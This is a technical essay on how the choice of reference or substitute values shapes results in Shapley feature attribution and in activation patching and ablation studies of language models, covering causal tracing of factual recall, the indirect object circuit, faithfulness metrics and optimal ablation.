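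The researcher could instead draw the substitute only from people who have never married. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, set out the two rules side by side. Let x_S be the features that stay and X_R the ones to fill in. Then

marginal: F(x, S) = average of f(x_S, X_R), with X_R drawn from p(X_R)

conditional: F(x, S) = average of f(x_S, X_R), with X_R drawn from p(X_R | x_S)

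The conditional rule replaces removed features with values that fit the features that stay, whereas the marginal rule doesn't take the remaining features into account. The two rules are equivalent if the features are independent, but with correlated features they can give different results about whether a feature matters at all.

Janzing and colleagues show this with two yes/no features that always agree and a model that uses only the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For example, x₁ might record whether a borrower has a mortgage and x₂ whether he pays mortgage interest. Half of all borrowers have a mortgage and pay interest on it, and the rest do neither. For a borrower with a mortgage, the model's average output under each rule is as follows.

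| Rule | Neither known | Only x₁ known | Only x₂ known | Both known | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the conditional rule, learning that the borrower pays interest means he must have a mortgage, so x₂ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 whenever it comes first. As a result, x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. If the two features agreed in only 90 percent of cases, x₂ would still score 0.2, and it would score 0 only if they were unrelated.

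The marginal rule detects that the model ignores x₂, but only by running the model on a borrower who pays interest on a mortgage he doesn't have. No real record could reveal this, because on real borrowers f = x₁ gives exactly the same outputs as a model that uses only x₂ or one that averages the two. The conditional rule gives all three models the same scores, while the marginal rule distinguishes them. A rule that strictly requires ordinary inputs therefore can't separate features that the data never separate.

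### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule by distinguishing a person's real attributes from the numbers that someone enters into a program. Having a mortgage and paying interest go together in the world, but anyone can change one entry in the program without changing the other and see how the output changes. Causal inference calls this an intervention. It breaks the link between the feature and the other features, and for the program's inputs its effect equals the marginal average. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee designed the popular SHAP software to estimate conditional averages, and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages were the right choice in the first place and that attempts to improve on the approximation were a mistake.

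They also tested both rules on linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. The marginal rule came closer to these values, but this is hardly independent evidence for the rule, because it yields exactly this formula for a linear model.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend the conditional rule in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. One of their experiments uses 10,000 synthetic records with 20 readings each. In 99 percent of the records, the readings are all near 0 or all near 1. The rest are outliers whose first five readings are near the opposite value from the other fifteen. An isolation forest detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five readings the highest scores. With the marginal rule, a quarter of the explanations failed to do this when the readings had very little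 noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. The conditional rule made far fewer errors. The marginal rule's splicing created new records that mixed zeros and ones. These really were outliers, so the explanations combined their effects with those of the original outlier.

In another experiment, they trained a network to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the entry for sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5 percent of people, but the marginal score for sex fell to zero while the conditional scores stayed similar. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that the conditional rule guarantees equal scores for any two models that agree on all realistic inputs, whereas the marginal rule guarantees this only for models that agree on every possible input. Under the marginal rule, a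 developer can therefore hide a model's reliance on sex by changing its predictions for unrealistic records while barely changing those for real people.

In the previous section's audit, changing only the entry for group would miss a model that infers group from a postcode. The conditional rule would give group some credit, but it would also do so when the correlation is harmless. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received a conditional score because it correlates with the inputs. An auditor who finds that sex has a high conditional score knows that sex predicts the model's output, but needs another test to find out why.

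Chen and colleagues think that each rule is right for some purposes. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to, so the explanation should be true to the model. They trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features under both rules, and set the top features to their average values one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. For a linear model this result was close to inevitable, as they more or less acknowledge, because the marginal rule ranks features by how much setting them to their averages would change the output.

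A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug wants an explanation that is true to the data, not to one particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to put weight on one gene from a correlated group and none on the rest. The conditional rule recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit across each group. But the marginal rule did about as well on an elastic net, which spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

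The distinction probably settles the loan and gene cases, but a complicated network may still behave erratically on impossible records, and a faithful account of that behaviour is of little use to the applicant either. The conditional rule, however, requires estimating p(X_R | x_S), often with a second model that can be wrong, and its scores can be less stable. If moving the input by one unit changes the model's output by at most L, the marginal rule keeps that limit for predictions from partial inputs. Lin and colleagues show that the conditional rule can raise it to L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible output and M measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features shifts with the known ones. The choice between such rules is still disputed, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution.

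### Where a language model recalls a fact

The same preference for ordinary references has changed how researchers study the internals of language models. The best-known test of this preference concerns the finding in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) that models recall facts in their middle layers.

Each layer of such a model contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added random noise to the subject's embeddings, with a spread three times that of ordinary embeddings. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they restored single parts of the network to their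 noise-free values and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

Restoring the full state of layer 15 at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the subject's name recovered much of what was lost, 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model recalls a fact in the MLPs of the middle layers, at the subject's last token. They reported that their method was robust to different noise settings.

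Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the noise with an ordinary input. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts of equal length, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". In one condition they added noise to the subject, as Meng and colleagues had done. In the other they replaced it with the subject of the paired prompt, so the damaged prompt was still an ordinary sentence with its own answer. In both conditions they restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time.

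Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak in the effect around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak did not stand out when they used swapping, whether they measured probability or logit difference. They repeated the experiment with windows of three and ten layers, and across window sizes the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

This weakens the claim about middle layers more than the other two. Zhang and Nanda also restored MLP outputs at every position in the prompt and calculated the ratio of the total effect at the subject's last token to the total at its middle tokens. Measured by probability, the ratio was 1.74 with noise and 4.33 with swapping. Measured by logit difference, it was 0.77 with noise and 1.22 with swapping. So the last token's relative effect is larger with the ordinary reference than with noise, which supports that part of the original account.

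Restoring a window of layers at once also contributes to the peak. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP at a time, they found a weak peak in the middle layers or none, with either kind of damage. Under the original conditions, which used noise and measured probability, restoring several layers together produced a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. Neighbouring layers may act jointly, or restoring them together may keep damaged information out. Either way, the sharp peak was found for a group of layers tested with noise, and it does not show where a fact is stored.

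One possible reason for the gap is that noise removes more information than a swap does. Noise can hide that the subject is a landmark at all, while swapping in Kinkakuji, another landmark, preserves that information. Layers that restore only the information that the subject is a famous building could then get credit with noise but not with swapping.

### Heads that help or hinder

Zhang and Nanda ran a similar comparison in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked out which attention heads do this task. Zhang and Nanda either added noise to the second "John" or swapped it for "Mary", then restored one head at a time across 500 prompts. They flagged every head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The table lists the heads they flagged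 with only one kind of damage, written as layer.head.

| Measure | Only with swapping | Only with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | none | 3.0 |
| Probability | 8.10, 9.9 | 3.0, 0.10 (as harmful), 11.10 (as harmful) |
| KL divergence | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10 (as harmful) |

The two methods disagree about one head when measured by logit difference and about several when assessed by the other measures. The measure itself explains the disagreement over head 11.10. This head does hurt performance, but swapping already reduces the probability of "Mary" to 0.03, so a harmful head can't lower it much further.

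The result for head 0.10 is more troubling. This head normally detects that "John" has occurred before, which helps the model answer "Mary", but noise gave it a negative effect, as if it made the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention pattern largely disappears under noise. The head is in the first layer and receives the noisy embedding directly, so they suspect that the noise breaks it.

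They found further signs of disruption in the heads that copy the final name. On undamaged prompts, these heads direct 0.58 of their attention to "Mary" on average. Swapping kept this pattern with the names exchanged, whereas noise split the attention into 0.26 for "Mary" and 0.21 for "John". The split alone is weak evidence of disruption, because it could result simply from losing the information about which name occurred twice. That loss is a less likely explanation for a second result. Restoring the heads that normally guide the copying brought back the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery), but only about half after noise (0.49).

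Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and explicitly don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory or inflated. Whether unnatural activations mislead in general is a separate question. Noise also doesn't always localize the effect more sharply. When they tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers concentrated the effect in particular MLP layers up to four times as strongly as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods concentrated it almost equally. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year, the two methods identified mostly different heads, and those found by swapping agreed better with earlier research. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping whenever possible and keeping noise for prompts that have no suitable counterpart.

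### Later tests of the factual-recall claim

Noise remains common. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses it in models that send each token through only some of their MLPs, although it measures the result by logit difference, as Zhang and Nanda recommend. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) also used noise in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, which examined 17 models and found that early MLPs were important in the GPT and LLaMA families. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the largest effects came from early attention layers instead.

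Choe and colleagues needed a second reference to support that result. When they restored the subject's state but held the early attention layers of the Qwen models at their noise-damaged values, the recovery hardly shrank, suggesting that those layers did not matter. They then set the outputs of attention and MLP layers to zero on undamaged prompts, and attention again appeared more important. They conclude that the first test had failed to suppress attention properly. The two tests may also measure different things, since the first leaves a damaged signal in place and the second leaves none.

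Methods that don't depend on noise also support the original location. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used noise to trace facts in models that fill in hidden words, and found the main site in the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. Gradient-based scores and an experiment that disabled MLPs pointed to the same site. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation, and found that early MLP and attention layers at the subject were important in every language model it tested. So the broad claim that models do much of their recall while processing the subject has held across several methods.

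The evidence is weaker for the claim that a fact is located in a particular layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three differently worded prompts and got layers 16, 12 and 20. Meng and colleagues had supported their account by successfully editing facts in a middle layer. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layer where edits work best is largely unrelated to the layer that tracing identifies, so successful edits can't confirm where a fact is located.

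Swapping in an ordinary input would not remove all this variation, because someone still has to choose that input. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with Kinkakuji, which is in another city, shows which components carry information about the city. Replacing it with the Louvre would show almost nothing about how the model arrives at "Paris", because the right answer would stay the same.

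## The view that the question fixes the reference

Kinkakuji and the Louvre are both ordinary subjects for a prompt about a landmark, so preferring ordinary inputs doesn't settle which to use as the reference. Many researchers who patch language models conclude that the right reference depends on what they want to know. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but misses those that respond the same way to both, such as any that detect that the answer is a country or that the sentence is about a political leader.

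These components score about zero no matter how much the model depends on them, like the component that detects English in the Colosseum example. To find the components that determine that the answer should be a country, a researcher would need a contrasting prompt whose answer isn't a country, such as "Angela Merkel is married to".

Researchers can likewise use the Colosseum prompt to investigate several questions. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest contrasting it with an Italian translation to find where the model represents the prompt's language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" instead locates the part of the model that determines which fact about the Colosseum to look up.

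Ablating a component and patching it can also give different results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the effect of patching a component depends on how much its contribution differs between the current prompt and a contrasting one. The effect of ablating it depends on how much it contributes on the current prompt, and neither quantity limits the other. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the contributions of two components add up to more than zero, and each contributes −0.5 on the current prompt and +1 on the contrasting prompt. The sum on the current prompt is −1, so the model answers "no". Ablating either component leaves −0.5, so the answer doesn't change and a researcher would call the component dispensable. Patching either one gives +0.5, which flips the answer and would lead a researcher who only patches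 to call it decisive.

### The indirect object circuit

The best-studied case is indirect object identification, the task from the previous section, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of 26 attention heads that produces most of this behavior in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this information to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

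To test the circuit, they ablated every head outside it and measured how strongly the model still preferred "Mary" to "John". They used mean ablation rather than zero ablation, partly because later components may rely on a head's average output. They took the averages over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the office, Charlie gave a book to". These averages preserve whatever is constant across the sentences, including their grammar and the fact that a head is outputting a name. Averaging over ordinary two-name sentences would have preserved too much, because every one of them repeats a name and the average would still carry that clue.

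The full model's average logit difference was 3.56. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the average was within 0.46 of that value, which gives the published faithfulness score of 87 percent.

The three-name sentences are one choice among several. Heimersheim and Nanda list other ways to change the names and describe what each change would let a researcher trace in the model.

| Change to "John and Mary … John" | Example | What patching traces |
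|---|---|---|
| New names in the same pattern | Alice and Bob … Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| Same names, other giver | John and Mary … Mary | The identity and position of the indirect object |
| One name changed so that none repeats | John and Mary … Alice | Features specific to the task, such as the repetition |
| Three new names | Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the relevant components |

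They recommend narrow changes for exploring, because these help to narrow down what each component tracks, and broad changes for confirming a complete circuit.

### How the 87 percent moves

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the published circuit fixed and varied the test. They measured faithfulness as the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers.

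| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
| Ablate connections (edges) instead of whole heads (nodes) | Substantially higher |
| Ablate at all token positions, not only those outside the circuit's specified positions | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
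| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Some combinations scored above 100 percent and others scored below 0. A score above 100 means the isolated circuit favors "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does, so the ablation has removed something that normally weakens this effect. A score below 0 means the circuit favors "John". Miller and colleagues think such scores would have made the original researchers much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to choose different connections.

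The change from ablating nodes to ablating edges is especially problematic for the published result. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating whole heads leaves every connection between two heads of the circuit intact, including connections that the description omits. Ablating edges at the specified positions tests the description more exactly, and gave a median score well over 100 percent.

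The gap between nodes and edges can also go in the opposite direction. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model must continue a sequence of tokens it has already seen once. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The extra connections help with the task but aren't in the circuit's description, so the looser test makes the description look better than it is.

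Another circuit that Miller and colleagues retested shows the difference between mean and resample ablation most clearly. Pythia-2.8B's task is to predict whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the entire model, it got about a third of the answers right, as random guessing would. When they resampled every activation from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it got none right. Mean ablation removes the evidence about the athlete, whereas resampling replaces it with evidence for a wrong answer. The published circuit also scored 0 percent under resampling. Miller and colleagues don't take this as a refutation, because the circuit's discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found a complete circuit.

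Some rows of the table represent the same question about the model. Averaging over more sentences, for example, mostly gives a better estimate of the same average. The result can also depend on whether the averaging is done before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Adding them up first gives 5 out of 5, or 100 percent, but the percentages for the individual prompts are 75 and 200, which average 137.5. A prompt on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can produce an enormous percentage, and a few of the prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. The published average of 87 percent therefore describes many individual prompts badly, whichever reference a researcher prefers.

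### A program whose circuit is known

The true circuit in GPT-2 is unknown, so researchers can't check which test was right. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Because researchers choose the program, they already know how the model works.

One of these programs outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are x's. For the string y, x, z, x, w the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. The first MLP marks which characters are x's. An attention head then averages these marks over the positions up to the current one and passes the result to the output. To do this, the head needs information about which positions come earlier, which it gets through a direct connection from the input that the program uses only for this purpose.

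Whether this connection belongs to the circuit depends on how one removes it:

1. Under zero ablation, the head receives zeros instead of position information. It can no longer tell which characters to average over, so the output is wrong and the connection must be part of the circuit.
2. Under resample ablation, the head receives what the connection carried for another string. The third character of that string is also in third place, so the position information is identical. The output doesn't change, and the connection can be left out.

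Mean ablation at each position would give the same result as resampling here, because the mean of a constant value is that value.

This disagreement had already affected a test of automated methods. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had used the compiled models to evaluate three algorithms that search for circuits, and none fully recovered the circuit treated as correct. That circuit was the set of connections needed under zero ablation, but the algorithms used or approximated resample ablation. The evaluation therefore counted it as an error when they left out a connection that made no difference in any of their experiments.

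When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit as the connections needed under resample ablation, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly, both for this program and for one that reverses a string. They also adapted two of the algorithms, which had originally ablated nodes, to ablate edges, so the perfect scores came from matching the unit of ablation as well as the substitute value.

They conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine a best circuit: "The ablation partly determines the task." The compiled model is unusually good evidence for this because nobody disputes how it works. Everyone can agree that the head uses position information and still disagree about whether the circuit should include the source of that information. Someone who wants to rebuild the program from nothing needs that connection, but it isn't needed to study how the model responds to different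 characters when it already knows their positions.

Miller and colleagues apply the same distinction to GPT-2. They recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the indirect object circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name at all, and mean ablation to those who take that decision as given. But researchers looking for the mechanism that decides to output a name may also need a different measure, because a component that raises the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally has no direct effect on the difference between them. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note that the measure defines the task just as the contrasting input does.

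### Does a clear question leave any choice?

In an online discussion of these results, one commenter argued that any question asked clearly enough has a correct kind of ablation. For example, someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. One of the researchers replied that this was exactly their point.

The same commenter asked why anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. The reply was that mean ablation takes about as much compute, and that resampling pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer. The commenter then distinguished three quantities. Let x be the activations inside the circuit, y the substitutes for those outside it, and f the output. Mean ablation computes f(x, average of y), and a single resample computes f(x, y) for one draw of y. The commenter thought both approximate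 a third quantity, the average of f(x, y) over many draws of y, which represents how the circuit typically behaves when the rest of the network carries unrelated information.

The output at the average activation can differ from the average output. Suppose y is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and a later component outputs y − 1 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The average of y is 1, so mean ablation gives an output of 0. A single resample gives 0 or 1, and the average over many resamples is 0.5. A researcher who wants to know the typical output should therefore average the outputs, not the activations.

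A question can do a lot to fix the reference, but only if it is very specific. "How does GPT-2 complete this sentence?" doesn't specify a set of alternative sentences, a unit of ablation or a set of positions. A question that includes all of these is close to a description of the experiment, so the claim that it picks out one ablation is almost true by definition. The claim is still useful because researchers who apply it have to state choices that they might otherwise leave to their software's default settings.

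Even "mean ablation" is incomplete unless we specify what the mean is taken over. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) show how much this can matter. They extracted circuits from a small Llama model for the previous section's task of completing a war's dates with a later year, keeping the search method fixed and changing only the substitute activation.

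| Substitute | Connections in the circuit | Shared with the first circuit | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all examples and positions | 28 | 28 | 19% |
| Average at each position separately | 33 | 14 | 41% |
| Activation from a matched prompt | 16 | 16 | 20% |

The third column follows from the reported circuit sizes and overlap scores. All 16 connections found with matched prompts are also among the 28 found with the overall average. We would expect this if the questions were nested. A matched prompt changes only the year, while the overall average also removes information about position and wording, so the model needs more connections to make up for the loss. On a task about matching verbs to singular or plural nouns, switching from the overall average to matched prompts made almost no difference, and the two circuits shared 24 of 25 connections.

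But different questions can't explain all the variation between circuits. Méloux and colleagues also repeated the search on random resamples of the same data, with the same kind of reference. Across their models and tasks, two such circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 (1 means identical), nearly the same as the 0.57 overlap between the circuits with 28 and 16 connections. So a researcher who finds different circuits with two references should check how much the circuit changes when the reference stays the same before concluding that the references correspond to different questions.

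### Two ways to alter a multiple-choice question

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) chose their references with this view in mind, and write that the contrasting prompt "essentially defines the task". They studied how a language model answers multiple-choice questions, where it must both find the right answer and produce its letter. In a simple example, the prompt states that an object is white and asks for its colour, with the options (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black and (D) brown.

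They altered such prompts in two ways. One was to swap the letters, so that white stays first in the list but carries the label B. The other was to swap the contents, so that the labels stay in order but white moves to second place. Either way, the right answer changes from A to B. They then copied activations from the original prompt into the altered one, at the line break that ends an option, and measured how much of the original answer's score returned. They patched either the option with the same letter or the option with the same content.

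| Model | Patch goes to the option with the same | Letters swapped | Contents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | letter | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | content | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | letter | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | content | 0.76 | 0.71 |

A researcher who swapped only the letters would conclude that it hardly matters, in either model, whether the patch follows the letter or the content, but swapping only the contents would show that following the content works much better in Llama and following the letter works better in Qwen. Wong and colleagues suggest that the activation at the end of an option mixes detailed information about the content with a smaller component tied to the letter, and that the two models organize this mixture differently.

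Some of their findings held for both kinds of swap. They trained a linear classifier to identify the winning option from the model's activations, and patched only the part of the activation the classifier used. Under either swap, this patch had almost no effect right after the list of options and a large effect at the last token before the answer. Together with evidence that the winning content is detectable earlier than its letter, this supports their account that the model first picks an option and later attaches the letter. Using two contrasts let them separate these steps, which they could not have done by comparing with an unrelated question.

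### When nobody knows which contrast matters

This view explains many disagreements that would otherwise look like errors. It is less helpful to an auditor who doesn't yet know what to ask. Suppose a language model assesses loan applications and has learned to favour applicants who mention a certain school. An auditor who suspects ethnic bias compares pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If both applications in a pair mention the school, the components that respond to it behave identically in both runs and get a score of zero. The auditor gets a correct answer about the effect of names but doesn't discover the preference for the school.

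Trying more contrasts helps, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise, but the number of possible contrasts grows quickly. If an application has 20 attributes, each with one alternative value, there are 20 ways to change one attribute and 190 ways to change two, and the auditor still has to think of the attributes. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) similarly objects that the contrasting templates used in patching take a lot of human effort, that results vary with the template, and that the analysis can't go beyond the templates chosen. Its own method traces the flow of information in a single run without any contrast, but it makes no interventions, so it doesn't directly test what the model would have done otherwise.

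Sometimes the data already contain the contrast. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, learn from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying these models, uses the preferred and rejected answers as the two runs. When there is no such pair, it offers zero ablation but warns that this can produce activations unlike those the model normally has. An auditor without a hypothesis could also start with zero ablation, or with optimal ablation, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) introduced to limit the damage done by the substituted value. Either method could reveal that the components responding to the school matter, but it would also pick out all the others the model needs, including those that handle grammar.

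The field's standards mostly assume that someone has already chosen the question. Mueller and colleagues fix the contrasting input for every example in their benchmark, which makes methods comparable but doesn't show how to choose a contrasting input for a new task. The example checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) begins by defining the behaviour and the hypotheses, and only near the end calls for repeating the test with other corruptions. Repeating it would reveal whether a finding depends on one contrast, but only if the reviewers think of a contrast that matters.

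Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, try to rely less on prior hypotheses. They first show that a good faithfulness score doesn't prove that researchers have asked about a single mechanism. A circuit for arithmetic scored 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, so the model apparently handles the two tasks differently. Yet a single circuit extracted from a mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. Rai and colleagues therefore group examples by which connections matter for each one, without using task labels, and extract a circuit for each group. An auditor could use this method to find that a model treats some loan applications differently from others. But the scores used for grouping come from contrasting prompts, so the method would still miss a feature that is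 the same in both prompts of every pair.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools that read a model's activations help explain its behaviour when researchers can't edit the prompt and observe the result. Three such tools gave no benefit for naturally occurring behaviours, although similar tools had helped audit models trained to have narrow quirks. The paper describes this as most worrying for harder cases "where no clean counterfactual exists", since editing the prompt is not an option there.

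An auditor can at least work out some of an experiment's blind spots in advance. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a head A that feeds a later head B, and summarize their outputs by the numbers a and b. If a researcher patches A, B recomputes its output, which in the simplest case follows a line b = ma + c. If the researcher patches B, A stays at its original value a₀. Now suppose that the model's output also contains the term

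(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

Patching A alone makes the second bracket zero, and patching B alone makes the first one zero. An experiment that patches one head at a time therefore can't detect this interaction, however many prompts it uses. Detecting it requires setting both heads at once. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the corresponding term was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, with two sites patched together as with one patched at a time.

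They then checked whether this blind spot mattered in the indirect object circuit. They changed one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name and measured how much this altered the effect of a head that copies the other name. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62 percent of its typical size, so the usual one-at-a-time measurements seem to have been safe for that pair. The calculation shows which of the mechanisms under consideration an experiment could tell apart, but it doesn't suggest new ones, so it would not have prompted the loan auditor to consider the school.

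## The view that the reference should do the least damage

An auditor with no particular contrast in mind can still ask how much the model depends on a given component. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson, derives a choice of reference from a version of this question, which is how well the model could have done on a task, at best, without the component. Suppose two substitutes give the model equally little information about the input, but one leaves it performing worse than the other. The component is gone in both cases, so the extra damage must come from the substitute. Li and Janson therefore use whichever substitute does the least damage.

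They measure damage by the loss gap, the average KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' predictions. A gap of zero means that ablating the component does not change the model's predictions.

### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a substitute can cause damage. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts information that is false or conflicts with what the rest of the network has computed.

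They illustrate the difference with a classifier with only two possible inputs. Suppose a model receives only the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, equally often, and relies on one component to tell them apart. If that component's information is removed, the model should assign "Rome" and "Paris" equal probability, for a loss of log 2 (about 0.69). If a researcher instead inserts the Louvre activation during the Colosseum prompt, the component supplies false information, so the model assigns "Paris" a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

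Spoofing can also produce a state that matches no input. For example, the prompt "Paris is not a city in the country of" has one more word than "Paris is a city in the country of", which shifts every word after "not" by one position. Copying a component's activations from the longer prompt into the shorter one, position by position, therefore puts what it computed for "a" where the shorter prompt has "city". Other components still carry information about "city", so later layers receive conflicting information.

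An ablation isolates the effect of deletion only if the substitute carries no information about the input. Li and Janson call an ablation total if the substitute is statistically independent of the input, and partial otherwise. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from a randomly chosen prompt are all total. The noise that Meng and colleagues added to the subject is partial, because a noisy embedding still contains traces of the original. Patching from a matched prompt is also partial, because the two prompts share most of their words. Even a mean can carry information about the input when prompts differ in length, because only the longest prompt may reach the last position, and the mean there is then that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson pooled the late positions to avoid this.

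### The optimal constant

Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with a single constant, the same for every input. Let g(a) be the loss gap when that constant is a:

g(a) = average over inputs x of KL(prediction on x, prediction on x with the component set to a)

The optimal constant a* is the value that makes g(a) as small as possible.

No total ablation does less damage than replacing the component with a*. Suppose a researcher draws the substitute A at random, independently of the input. The inputs for which A = a are still a representative sample, so the expected damage on them is g(a). The overall expected damage is therefore the average of g(A), which can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*). Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which every draw is the same. The argument fails for partial ablation, because a substitute that depends on the input can vary between inputs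 in ways that reduce the damage.

No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed. They start with the constant at the component's mean activation. Then they repeatedly run a batch of prompts through the ablated model, compute how a slight change in the constant would change the loss, and move the constant in the direction that lowers the loss. If the rest of the network were linear and the loss were squared error, the mean would already be optimal.

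The proof guarantees the smallest gap, but Li and Janson acknowledge that some of that gap can still come from spoofing rather than deletion. A component that always transmits strong and exact information may have no output value that means "unknown".

### How much of the damage was spoofing?

Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The table compares the resulting loss gaps. "Matched prompt" means the same sentence with new names.

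| Substitute | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with matched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation were avoidable. Li and Janson attribute all of this avoidable damage to spoofing.

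The comparison with matched prompts is the most informative. A matched prompt changes only the names in a sentence, so it deletes no more information than a constant does, yet its average gap is more than eight times as large. The two gaps are close for the median component, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference. Presumably these components carry the names, so a matched prompt gives them wrong names, while a constant gives them none.

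The two methods still rank components similarly, which matters because matched prompts are not always available and a constant needs no second prompt. Li and Janson give the example of a model that has to follow directions. Swapping "Make a left turn" and "walk forward one block" changes the words at many positions, so activations from the two versions don't line up.

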